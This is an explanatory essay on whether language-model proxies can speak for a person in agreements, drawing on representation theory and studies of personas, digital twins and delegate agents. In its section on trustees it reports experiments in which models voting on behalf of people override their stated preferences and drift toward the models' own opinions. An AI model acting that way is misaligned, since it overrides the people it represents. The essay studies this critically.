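# Whether a language-model proxy can represent a person's standpoint in agreement

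## Language models that speak for people in agreements

A language-model proxy is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, whose output other people treat as what a particular person says, prefers or accepts. That person is the proxy's principal, whether or not they asked for it. Survey researchers use proxies to predict questionnaire answers, and marketing firms use them to test products. Recently, several research groups have also used proxies in discussions that end in an agreement, such as a shared budget or a rule for how an AI system should behave. In these discussions, the proxy answers yes or no for the principal, and everyone else acts on that answer.

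Whether language models should speak for people in agreements is partly an engineering question about how closely a program can follow one person's standpoint (their view of a matter and the reasons, experience and priorities behind it). It is also part of a much older question about when anyone may speak for another person.

### How a model comes to answer as someone

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing until it predicts well what comes next in a book, a news article or a forum thread. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that to continue a forum argument plausibly, the model needs some working picture of each participant's goals, temperament and way of writing. Training therefore produces a large repertoire of characters, and a second round of training, on dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant, refines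 the one character that most users meet. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains why proxies are so easy to make. Making one for a new principal doesn't require a new program, only enough text that the most likely continuation is what that person would say.

The simplest such text is a persona prompt, a written description of a person or type of person with an instruction to answer as them. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) wrote 3,200 of these from an international survey of adult skills to explore how Canadians in different circumstances might receive their government's new AI strategy. Each description covered traits including schooling, work, household, use of digital technology, health and trust in other people. They instructed the model not to add personal details and had it rate 20 policies as each persona, with a short reason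 for each rating. Das and colleagues state that the ratings are not estimates of Canadian public opinion.

A richer proxy usually works the same way, with more text. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, first about their lives and then about their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. For each new question, the software puts the whole transcript into the prompt and instructs the model to imitate the speaker. The model itself has learned nothing about the person and cannot imitate them without the transcript, although people often call this the proxy's memory. The form of the record also matters. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave models one person's past survey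 answers either as a narrative summary or as the raw questions and answers. When the full record was available, every model they tried predicted new answers better from the raw version.

The alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples, changing its internal parameters so that the information no longer has to be in the prompt. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an openly available model on some participants' interviews and answers, then tested it on others. According to *Who are you?* (2026), one earlier comparison found that fine-tuning better captures how a person chats, while methods that look up the person's past statements do better on opinions and preferences. Opinions matter far more for an agreement. A proxy that sounds like someone but gets their view wrong is arguably worse than one that gets both wrong, because listeners are more likely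 to believe it.

### Why anyone would want this

The idea of giving every citizen a personal AI representative goes back to César Hidalgo, who directs a research group on collective learning and, in *Augmented Democracy*, dates the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile in January 2018. Proposals for software agents as political proxies had appeared by 2005, but the technology to make them work did not exist. Under augmented democracy, each citizen would have a digital twin that predicts how they would vote on every bill before parliament. Hidalgo's argument starts from attempts at direct democracy that hardly anyone used. Madrid, a city of millions, let its residents decide online how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo concludes that people lack the time and attention to participate, and that more communication technology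 will not fix this.

Under Hidalgo's proposal, people would supply their data voluntarily and could withdraw it at any moment. They would correct the twin when it predicted wrongly, and they could swap its algorithm for another from an open marketplace. Hidalgo wanted non-binding experiments and did not want to replace existing democracy.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, took up the idea with language models and added a second motive. Parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes one candidate's energy plan has to take the same candidate's tax plan with it, and a personal agent could let the voter choose them separately. The data came from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from a pool of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned several models on half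 of the volunteers, using sentences that gave a person's age, sex, education, location and politics, along with the policy they picked and the one they passed over. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. For each person in that half, the models had only a demographic profile to go on, which the phrase "personalized digital twin" obscures.

Here, an agreement procedure is a series of steps by which parties with different views arrive at terms they can all accept. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) use a typical one in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. Three to five people see a question, for instance whether the country should adopt a universal basic income, and each writes an opinion. A mediating model drafts a statement meant to win everyone's approval. Each person criticizes the draft, and the mediator revises it. Every participant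 therefore has to write both an opinion and a criticism, and Jarrett and colleagues try to have a proxy write them for a person who is absent.

The same gap is much wider when people are trying to agree on how an AI system should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec (the public document on how its models should behave), and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. But a deployed system keeps running into questions that nobody thought to include in the survey.

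Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, the family of theories on which the right rule is the one that the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. Ideally everyone affected would meet and negotiate. Since that is seldom feasible, they suggest that an AI system choose among substitutes that take different amounts of effort. It can call for bargaining among real people when a case is new and needs a definitive settlement. For a familiar case, it can apply a rule stored from earlier bargains. The intermediate option is what they call virtual bargaining, in which the system models each party and simulates the negotiation. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) also uses virtual bargaining, starting from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's test of whether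 anyone could reasonably reject a principle.

The mathematics that Levine and colleagues offer shows where a proxy would fit. They borrow a measure from the game theorist John Nash and score a possible arrangement $x$ by the product

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x),$$

where $\Delta u_i(x)$ is what party $i$ gains from the arrangement compared with having no agreement. The system should then pick whichever method, simulated or real, promises the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using it. Because the gains multiply, an arrangement that leaves one party with nothing scores zero however well the others do, so a mistake about a single person can sink a good rule or rescue a bad one. In virtual bargaining it is the model of each party that supplies these terms. The score comes out the same whether the party said anything or not.

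In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) give further reasons for using proxies. They built agents that each interview one person and then argue for that person in a group discussion of AI safety policy, while a separate program writes the policy and revises it as the discussion goes on. They argue that such agents could take part in far more discussions than a human has time for, including discussions of technical subjects that a person would need training to follow. The agents could also weigh private information that companies and governments cannot readily share with the public. However, a person who is not allowed to see that information is badly placed to judge what their agent did with it.

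### The persona, the twin and the delegate

In an invented case, a developer makes an AI assistant for people who receive care at home. It reminds them to take their pills, logs visits and overhears a good deal. The developer has to draft a rule on when the assistant may report a lapse in care, such as a missed dose or a visit cut short. The current draft lets it report to the care agency at once, without first telling the worker on duty. Maria, one of these workers, works nights and is asleep in the afternoon, when the consultation on the rule meets. The developer still wants care workers to be "present", and could do three quite different things.

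A developer might write a demographic persona, such as a woman in her forties with a vocational certificate who works nights in home care and rents her flat. The developer could write this without ever having heard of Maria. The description fits her and thousands of others, so the model cannot answer for her in particular. Das and colleagues used this kind of proxy. Each of their descriptions began with one survey respondent's record but kept only selected traits, and one record sometimes served for several personas. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that a researcher can combine models of individuals to represent any group, but cannot separate a model of a group into individuals.

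Personas also tend to agree readily. In the Canadian study, 99.5% of the support ratings fell in the upper half of the scale. When Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 trial deliberations to draft a written policy on behalf of simulated people, every one ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed. (One trial produced something like whistleblower protection for AI agents that report other agents, which is close to the developer's problem.) The real counterparts of these personas might have agreed as well, but neither experiment tested this. Still, a developer who wants approval from night-shift care workers can quickly generate several hundred personas that are likely to give it.

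The developer might instead build a digital twin, a proxy made from one individual's own data. If Maria's agency hands over five years of her visit notes, shift messages and staff surveys, the twin may pick up details that no demographic description contains, such as the time the agency reprimanded her for leaving a client early when the next client on her round had fallen. A twin can be built openly, as with the people who sat for two-hour interviews with Park and colleagues. But the method also works without the person's cooperation, and the twin that matters most for questions of consent is the one that Maria never requested and may not know about.

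Such twins are already practical. Kinzinger and Hartmann built theirs from a long-running German household survey not designed for the purpose, and the twins performed in the same range as those made from specially collected data. They consider this encouraging for firms with loyalty programmes and customer records. The OECD AI incident monitor's entry *Company Uses AI to Clone Departed Employees* (2026) describes Chinese companies that trained models on former employees' documents and messages, sometimes without explicit consent, so that the copies could continue the work. In Britain, the MP Chi Onwurah announced a bill for September 2026, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, that would ban creating a digital twin of a person without their explicit consent, with exemptions for purposes such as educational research.

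Finally, the developer might let Maria send a delegate agent, a proxy that she has authorized and can instruct, correct and dismiss. She talks to it for half an hour before a shift. She tells it that she can live with reports to the agency if the worker hears first, and that it should check with her before accepting anything about reports to families. Later she reads what it said. The delegate may run on the same model as the persona and the twin, and the transcript of her half-hour may be shorter than the twin's file, but it differs from both because she controls it.

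The labels in the literature do not match these distinctions. Hidalgo's "digital twin" is effectively a delegate, since it uses data its owner volunteers and the owner has the right to correct it, while the twins in the Brazilian experiment are closer to personas. It is safer to classify a proxy by what information its makers gave it and who can overrule it than by what they call it.

### What Maria's yes could mean

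Suppose that all three proxies come back with the same line: Maria accepts the draft.

The proxy is accurate if Maria, with the draft in front of her, would accept it for roughly the reasons the proxy gave. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a group that works on public input into AI, proposes a demanding test called the "Volitional Turing Test". An agent passes if the person it represents could not tell its choices from their own.

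An agent could pass that test and still not be entitled to answer for Maria. Her sister may know exactly what Maria thinks of the rule but cannot sign for her. A proxy's entitlement to speak depends on what Maria did, or on some office or institution that gives the proxy its standing, so more data about her will not settle the question. The twin may well be the most accurate of the three proxies and still have the weakest claim to speak for her, while the delegate has a claim but may have misunderstood her.

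Consent is an act by which a person changes what others may do to them. When a patient consents to an operation, the surgeon may do what would otherwise be an assault.

The draft rule would have a machine observe Maria at work and report on her, so her consent could affect what the developer and the agency may do. Onwurah adopts the definition of consent in British data protection law, which requires "a statement or [...] a clear affirmative action" by which the person signifies agreement. Neither the persona's yes nor the twin's is an act of Maria's, however well either predicts her, though the developer might still learn something useful about the draft from each. The delegate's yes is harder to classify because Maria briefed the agent and sent it in. She may have authorized it to bind her or only to put her case, and the half hour she had before a night shift may not have been enough to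 make that clear.

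## What makes something a representative

Authorization is one answer to what makes someone a representative, and political theorists have given several others. Most of them start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which examined how people use the word. To represent, Pitkin wrote, is to make present again. A representative is supposed to make Maria present at the consultation while she is asleep. But people also say that a flag, a statistical sample, an ambassador and a member of parliament each represent somebody, in quite different ways. Pitkin sorted these uses into four "views" of representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin never explained how the four fit together, and they can require contradictory things of the same representative. A proxy may therefore count as Maria's representative on one view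 and not on another.

### Pitkin's four views

Under the formalistic view, someone is a representative if arrangements for authorization and accountability are in place. Authorization comes before the representative acts, when an election, an appointment or a signed power of attorney gives them the right to act for others. Accountability comes afterwards, when the people represented can demand an explanation, or punish or remove the representative. A member of parliament who won the seat fairly and must stand for re-election meets this test, even if they contribute nothing to debates. Pitkin objected that the formalistic view sets no standard for what a representative does between elections.

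On the symbolic view, a representative stands for people as a flag or a monarch does, provided those people accept it. But their acceptance can come from ceremony, habit or propaganda, and may have little to do with what the symbol does for anyone. A twin that spoke in Maria's voice might be well received at the consultation for similar reasons. Even then, this view requires Maria's own acceptance, and she hasn't met the twin.

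On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the people represented by sharing their background, experience or interests, and is judged by how accurate the likeness is. Pitkin objected that this view left "no room for representation as accountability". A representative can be criticised as a poor likeness, but resembling people is not an action that the representative could be asked to justify.

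The substantive view, which Pitkin favoured, judges representatives by what they do. Pitkin's formula is that representatives must further the interests of the people they represent, and must do so in a way that is "responsive to them". The view's weakness is that people disagree about what an interest is. It could be whatever people say they want, or what is good for them, whether or not they want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that political scientists have tended to study expressed preferences instead, because they lack a definition of interests that they could measure.

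A representative doesn't have to carry out the principal's literal wishes. But under the second half of Pitkin's formula, the principal must be capable of judgment and action, have wishes that are "potentially there and potentially relevant", and not object to what the representative does in their name. A vet acts in a dog's interest without representing the dog in this sense. The twin has a related problem because Maria's opinions shaped it through her visit notes, but nothing she thinks after the developer copies the files can affect it. If she changes her mind next week about reports to the agency, the twin will still give last year's answer.

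The table applies each view to the three proxies, on the assumption that the developer built the twin without telling Maria.

| View | Demographic persona | Digital twin | Delegate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalistic: authorization | None from Maria | None from Maria | Yes, though its scope is unclear |
| Formalistic: accountability | None; Maria doesn't know it exists | None, for the same reason | Maria can read the record, correct the agent and dismiss it |
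| Symbolic | Only if care workers accept it as standing for them | Only if Maria accepts it | Likely, since Maria chose to send it |
| Descriptive | Fits her type | Probably the closest likeness | Depends on what she said in half an hour |
| Substantive | May help care workers, but cannot respond to Maria | May judge her interests well, but cannot respond to her now | Can respond, if it understood her and checks back |

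### Why a likeness is not enough

Someone might object that the twin falls short in the table only because current twins are imperfect, and that an exact likeness would lack nothing.

Suppose that Maria has a colleague, Ana, who works the same nights and agrees with her about every clause of the draft. Ana goes to the consultation on her own behalf and votes against the draft. The developer now has decent evidence of what Maria would have said, but Ana was not representing Maria. Ana could have changed her mind without wronging anyone, and Maria would have had no right to complain or to send someone else in Ana's place. Maria could have hired a lawyer to represent her, even one who had never worked a night shift. Making Ana more like Maria would give the developer better evidence, but it would not make Ana her representative.

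Pollsters call a random sample of care workers "representative" because its opinions resemble those of the whole workforce. That resemblance is a good reason to consult the sample, but it doesn't entitle its members to accept terms for everyone else. Ordinary citizens have done something closer to that when an institution has given them the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Citizens' Assembly in British Columbia, whose unelected, nonprofessional members assessed the province's electoral system and designed a new one. Their likeness to other citizens was a reason to trust them, but their mandate came from the government, and their proposal then went to a provincial referendum.

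A language model does more than a portrait or a sample, because it writes objections, answers the other parties and votes. But the fact that a proxy behaves as Maria would does not show that it acts on her behalf. An actor who plays Maria on stage also argues as she would, and does it for the theatre. The developer decides which questions to put to the twin, how many times to run it and when to stop.

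Likeness can still matter. Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist at Harvard, argued in 1999 that it does in particular circumstances, for instance when a group has good reason to mistrust outsiders. This is a reason to choose representatives who are like the people they represent, but someone must still choose them.

### Recognition and authorization

Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, thinks that most accounts confuse whether someone is a representative with whether they ought to be. The United Nations seats ambassadors from dictatorships, and other states negotiate with them as representatives of their countries, although the people there never chose them. Rehfeld's general theory, published in 2006, is meant to cover such cases. It holds that a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. The audience applies what Rehfeld calls a rule of recognition, which might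 be "whoever won the election" or "whoever arrives with a letter from the foreign ministry". The rule can be unjust, and the audience need not include any of the people represented.

A model could already meet this definition. If the developer and the other participants adopt the rule that a twin built from five years of work records speaks for an absent worker, then the twin is Maria's representative in that consultation. This would hold even if the twin were inaccurate and Maria would be furious to hear of it. Wendy Salkin, who studies informal and self-appointed representatives, holds a compatible view of how audiences confer the role, but insists that an audience's acceptance is not authorization.

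Rehfeld's theory seems right about who holds the power. A proxy is effective because other people are willing to act on its output, and whoever writes the rules of the consultation controls that willingness. But for the same reason, the theory can't settle whether the developer should admit the twin, only describe what will happen if they do.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines representatives more strictly, as those who speak or act for people who have authorized them to do so. On this definition the persona and the twin do not represent Maria, however the people in the room treat them. The delegate agent might, since authorization depends on what Maria does, not on the model's inner workings.

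The definition faces two difficulties. First, it looks too narrow to cover a court-appointed guardian, who speaks for someone in a coma without that person's authorization. One can say that the court's authorization replaces the person's, but then the replacement has to come from an institution with the standing to give it, and a software developer doesn't obviously qualify. Second, a human representative normally agrees to take the job and thereby owes the principal something. A model can output "I accept", but if it then concedes a point that Maria told it to hold, it isn't clear that it has broken an obligation, or that it could have had one. If anyone is accountable to Maria, it is presumably the company that runs the agent.

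So Rehfeld and Pettit would disagree about whether an accepted but unauthorized twin is a representative. This is partly a dispute about the word. Rehfeld's usage is more useful for explaining why the twin's vote changed the outcome. But audience acceptance is not enough for the vote to commit Maria to anything. If it were, the audience could commit her by agreeing among themselves that the vote had done so.

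### Choosing someone who already agrees

People can authorize a representative without instructing her. They often vote for a candidate because she already thinks as they do, and then let her use her own judgment. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, called this "gyroscopic" representation, because the representative keeps to her own direction as a gyroscope does. She distinguished it from the traditional "promissory" form, in which politicians make promises and voters judge them by whether they kept them. She also described anticipatory representation, where politicians act on what they expect voters to reward at the next election, and surrogate representation, where a legislator speaks for people in other districts. Mansbridge accepted that none of the three alternatives to promissory representation meets the standards of accountability theorists had developed for it, but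 argued that each has standards of its own.

In the gyroscopic form, voters change what the legislature does by choosing who enters it, not by changing what the representative does. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, argued that relying on selection in this way makes sense when the agent already wants, for their own reasons, to act much as the principal would like, and the principal has good information about those reasons or about a record of past conduct from which to infer them. If both conditions hold, effort spent on choosing well is worth more than supervision. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, added that selection is efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly. A proxy in a long negotiation over a changing draft is in much the same position.

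A model might meet the condition about information better than any politician, because no candidate for office would agree to be tested as extensively as a model can be. Maria could test several agents on a hundred invented cases of missed doses and short visits in one evening and keep the one whose answers she liked best.

The condition about motives is harder to meet. A politician's commitments usually come from somewhere other than the campaign, such as a religious upbringing or twenty years in a trade union, so voters expect them to hold when an unforeseen decision comes up. A prompted proxy agrees with Maria because of its prompt, and with a different prompt the same model would have agreed with the care agency. I think an agent that reliably keeps its direction would still give Maria everything she wants from convictions, even if it has none. But her hundred cases test its reliability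 only in situations she thought of, and with people, we predict what they will do in other situations mostly from their reasons.

Mansbridge also had a psychological argument for supervising representatives lightly. She cites an experiment in which researchers paid some people to solve puzzles and then stopped. Those people then solved fewer puzzles on their own than people who had never been paid. Close control may likewise weaken a legislator's own motivation to do the job well. There is no similar reason to think that reading a model's transcript will discourage it, so this argument for light supervision doesn't apply to models.

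The gyroscopic form does not support the twin's claim to represent Maria either. The developer picked the twin, so the developer exercised the voter's power, even though the twin may well share Maria's direction more closely than any agent she could pick. Mansbridge's account also has voters hear from their representative after choosing one. Under what she calls deliberative accountability, representative and constituent question each other to find out whether they still agree.

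### Delegates and trustees

Mansbridge counts trustees as the least democratic variety of gyroscopic representative because they claim to know better than the voters, a claim that other gyroscopic representatives need not make.

The classic dispute is over what a representative should do when they disagree with the people they represent. A delegate follows the expressed wishes of those they represent, a position theorists associate with James Madison, while a trustee follows their own judgment of what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774. He told them that a representative owes voters his own judgment, and that giving it up whenever they disagree with him would be a betrayal, not a service. Burke withdrew from the 1780 contest at Bristol after losing the voters' support.

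Pitkin thought that both sides were right about part of the concept. Representatives have to act independently, or they are only messengers. But the people they represent must also, in some sense, be acting through them, or the representatives merely hold power. Pitkin's responsiveness condition allows for both, as long as representatives and the people they represent are rarely in serious conflict.

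Rehfeld later argued that the labels "delegate" and "trustee" combine three separate questions: whether a representative aims at the good of everyone or of some part, whose judgment they rely on, and how responsive they are to sanctions. Burke aimed at the good of the whole nation, relied on his own judgment, and could lose his seat. Maria's agent might aim at her good alone, rely on its own judgment about the wording of clauses and on her judgment about reports to families, and be subject to dismissal at any moment. The vocabulary is awkward here because Maria can tell her delegate agent to behave as a trustee. Conversely, a model can follow someone's predicted wishes exactly, and so behave as a delegate, without that person's authorization.

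One argument for letting the agent use its judgment is that Maria had only half an hour to brief it, and the draft may since have gained a clause that would take shifts away from her. If the agent can detect this and she can't, a strict delegate would serve her badly. The important question is then where the agent's judgment about her interests comes from.

### What happens when a model acts as a trustee

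Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested this with 100 fictional American voters. GPT-4o wrote a detailed biography of each, including job, income, religion, health and party. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on the voters' behalf on 15 policies, each of which also appeared in a reversed wording. Ten of the policies covered contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five, which included vaccination and water fluoridation.

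In the delegate condition, the model simply predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well off the person would be if the policy passed and if it failed, on a scale from 0 to 100. One version had the model give six scores for each outcome, covering successive five-year periods, and added them up as

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^{t} u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the score for period $t$ and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the last five years weigh nearly as much as the first. The trustee votes yes if the total for "yes" is higher than the total for "no". The other version used only one short-term and one long-term score for each outcome and took a weighted average.

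GPT-4o's vote for one of the fictional voters depended on whether it acted as her delegate or her trustee. She is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 for her in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it, so it would vote yes for her however the short and long term were weighted.

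The other is a Republican manager who looks after elderly parents, and the policy is universal healthcare. Claude's delegate vote was no. Its trustee scores were 55 (short term) and 70 (long term) if the policy passed, and 75 and 50 if it failed. Let $w$ be the weight on the long term. The trustee then votes yes when

$$55(1-w) + 70w > 75(1-w) + 50w,$$

which works out as $w > 0.5$. So the manager's vote depends on whether a designer sets that number at 0.45 or 0.55.

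To find out which way the trustees' votes were shifting, Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without a biography, whether it would support each policy as good for society. They called the answer the model's default stance. The defaults leaned liberal on the contested policies. The table gives the percentage of votes on those policies that matched the default, with the trustee weighted towards the long term.

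| Votes matching the model's default (contested policies) | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
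| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Every model moved towards its own opinion when it judged what was good for someone else, mostly in its judgments for Republican and poorer voters. The models' own opinions also differed. Claude Sonnet opposed raising the minimum wage while the other three supported it, so a voter's trustee could change sides if the voter switched providers.

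On the five policies with expert agreement, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with the experts across all five policies rose from 68% to 87%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which on average moved slightly away from the experts, mainly because its answers about tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording. Fulay and colleagues present the shift towards the experts as a benefit to weigh against the bias, but I'm less sure that the two effects are separate. As the paper acknowledges, the models' default answers on these policies almost always matched the experts' views. A model that reasoned carefully about each voter's interests would therefore have produced much the same result as one that drifted towards its own default answers.

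The word "bias" may also be too harsh in places. Public pensions and free healthcare tend to help people on low incomes, and an honest judge who considered only what these voters stood to gain might well move the same way. The deeper problem is that the instructions had the model score benefits to the individual. If a voter opposes a pension on principle, knowing that she would gain from it, the trustee will almost automatically override her. Delegate and trustee views of representation have always differed on whether a person's convictions belong among their interests, and this scoring implicitly excludes them.

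Since the voters were invented, no one could check the delegate votes either, and the 19% for Republicans may partly reflect a caricature of Republicans. All four models are also much less capable than current ones. But the gap between delegate and trustee on contested policies was wider in the larger model of each pair (15 points against 13 for the Claude models, 20 against 10 for the GPT models). This gives some reason to doubt that greater capability alone will close the gap.

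Fulay and colleagues conclude that users should know if a system is going to act as a trustee. If Maria knew this about a delegate agent, she could tell it that her objection to family reports is a matter of principle, and that no estimate of her long-term welfare should outweigh it. With the persona or the twin, the developer decides how much her objection counts against such an estimate.

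## What a proxy must track

If Fulay and colleagues had used real voters, they could have checked the delegate votes, but they would first have needed to decide what counts as a match. A proxy might match a person by using the person's words, casting the person's vote, or merely producing the result the person would have produced.

Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the result. In *Habermolt* (2026), Low, Duys and colleagues, who run a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, call that team's work the closest earlier work to their own.

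### Three ways to match a person

In this account, $n$ participants go through a procedure together. At each step there is a state $x$, which contains everything that has happened so far, and each participant responds with an utterance $u$, such as an opinion, a critique or a vote. A participant's behaviour $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each utterance in each state. The decision mechanism $\tau$, such as a chair who counts hands or a model that drafts a compromise, turns the state and the utterances into the next state. The procedure stops after a fixed number of steps, and the final state is the outcome $\omega$. The outcome function $f(\pi,\tau)$ gives the probability of each outcome when participants with behaviours $\pi$ go through mechanism $\tau$. Each participant's payoff depends on the outcome and on what they prefer.

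Let $\pi^*$ be the behaviour of the real group and $\tilde{\pi}$ the group's behaviour when proxies replace one or more participants. Jarrett and colleagues consider three tests of whether the two are equivalent.

The strictest is cloning. In every state, the proxy must produce every utterance with the same probability as the person, so that $\tilde{\pi}(u|x)=\pi^*(u|x)$.

The one-step test looks at what the utterances do. Take a function $Q$ that scores any state together with what the participants say in it. For a group with behaviour $\pi$, let $V_{\pi}(x')$ be its average score in state $x'$, over everything the group might say there. From any starting point, both groups must have the same expected score one step later:

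$$\sum_{x'}\tau(x'|x,u)\,V_{\pi^*}(x')=\sum_{x'}\tau(x'|x,u)\,V_{\tilde{\pi}}(x').$$

This has to hold for every mechanism and every scoring function in some chosen class.

The proxies pass the outcome test if every participant can expect the same final payoff with them as without them, regardless of how the procedure reaches it.

A clone passes the one-step test, and any proxy that passes the one-step test also passes the outcome test. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the outcome test admits additional proxies when payoffs don't depend on some feature of the utterances, such as tone. A proxy that differs only in tone can still fail the one-step test, because some scoring function might reward a particular tone.

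Their measure of how far a proxy falls short comes from the outcome test:

$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*,\tilde{\pi})=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T},\,Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}Q(\omega),\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}Q(\omega)\Big).$$

The score compares what each participant can expect to get when the real people take part with what they can expect when the proxies do. It is the largest such gap, measured with $\mathcal{L}$, across every mechanism in the class $\mathcal{T}$ and every payoff function in the class $\mathcal{Q}$. Despite the name, lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

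They prefer this to cloning for two reasons. First, cloning is too strict a standard, since Maria's proxy would fail for writing "too short" where she writes "rushed". Second, it doesn't guarantee the same outcomes the person would have brought about, because a proxy that is slightly off at each step can steer a discussion somewhere the person would never have taken it, and then respond to that. A perfect clone would avoid this second problem, but every actual proxy is imperfect.

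### A trial with written critiques

To test whether a model could meet this standard, Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 discussions ("episodes") among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. The mediator was the Habermas Machine, another DeepMind system. It produced a draft from the participants' own opinions, and the proxies wrote only the critiques of that draft.

The team fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. They trained on 1,332 discussions and tested on the other 330, and no person or question appeared in both sets. A model's only information about the person therefore came from its prompt, which held their opinion on the question, the draft, and what they had written about other questions. Adding a demographic profile made almost no difference to the predictions, but using it in place of the person's other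 writings made them much worse.

A separate payoff model then estimated how much each person would agree with the revised statement when it was based on the real critiques and when it was based on the proxies' critiques. The fine-tuned proxies lowered estimated agreement little or not at all, whether they replaced one participant or everyone. The same models without fine-tuning lowered it significantly.

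The team also had a larger model, PaLM 2, compare the revised statements. When a proxy replaced one participant, the choice of proxy made little difference, and even the small model without fine-tuning came within 13% of the best possible score. When proxies replaced everyone, the small model's gap grew to 30%, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

The scores can miss important omissions, as one sample shows. A participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The large fine-tuned model's output included this warning. The small fine-tuned model's output correctly expressed agreement and said the statement captured the nuances well, but it omitted the warning, which was the one thing this participant wanted the mediator to consider.

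The participants never judged what the proxies wrote for them. The agreement scores came from a model that predicts what a person would accept, so one proxy was used to test another. Jarrett and colleagues concede that fidelity is "most solidly grounded in human endorsement" and recommend that later studies ask the people being represented. They built their proxies for simulation, so that designers can try out a procedure before people use it, and do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

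### A lone "no" among five votes

Suppose the developer of the care assistant puts the draft to a vote among five people. Four vote yes. Maria, the fifth, would vote no, but her proxy votes yes. Adoption is worth 1 to each of the four and −1 to Maria, and rejection is worth 0 to everyone.

| Voting rule | With Maria's own vote | With the proxy's vote | Gap in each person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
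| Majority | 4–1, adopted | 5–0, adopted | 0 |
| Unanimity | 4–1, rejected | 5–0, adopted | 1 |

Under majority rule, a proxy that reversed Maria's vote passes the outcome test perfectly. Under unanimity, the same proxy has cost her a veto.

The measure is the largest gap across a class of mechanisms, so this proxy's score depends on whether the class includes unanimity. In the DeepMind experiment, the class contained only the mediator. Good results there don't carry over to procedures in which each party can block the agreement, as they usually can in contractualist procedures.

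Maria's vote would not have changed the result under majority rule, so a defender of the outcome test could reply that she lost nothing. But she may care how her vote is recorded. The care agency will read that all five supported the draft, and may treat her later complaint accordingly. The formalism can include this concern if the published list of votes is part of the outcome and her payoff depends on it. However, the more of the proceedings a tester counts as the outcome, the closer the outcome test comes to cloning.

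Nor does a long series of votes solve the problem. Suppose that the other four each vote yes with probability 0.8, independently of one another. Maria's vote decides a majority vote only when they split two against two, which happens with probability

$$6\times 0.8^2\times 0.2^2\approx 0.15.$$

A proxy that got her vote wrong every time would therefore leave about 85% of outcomes unchanged. Under unanimity, her "no" is decisive whenever the other four agree, which happens with probability $0.8^4\approx 0.41$.

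The mediator in the experiment may have worked more like a majority vote. Jarrett and colleagues think replacing one critique had little effect because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. If so, a bad proxy scored almost as well as a good one in that condition partly because neither proxy's critique had much influence on the revised statement. A proxy could leave out the only dissenter's objection, and the revised statement might barely change.

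However, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine gave minority views too much weight after the critiques. Both observations could be true, since a critique can be an outlier by missing the point, and two people in five can share a minority view. Neither shows what happens to a lone, well-argued objection. In much larger groups, the evidence suggests that minority views are neglected. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model covered the views of self-described minorities less well than those of other people.

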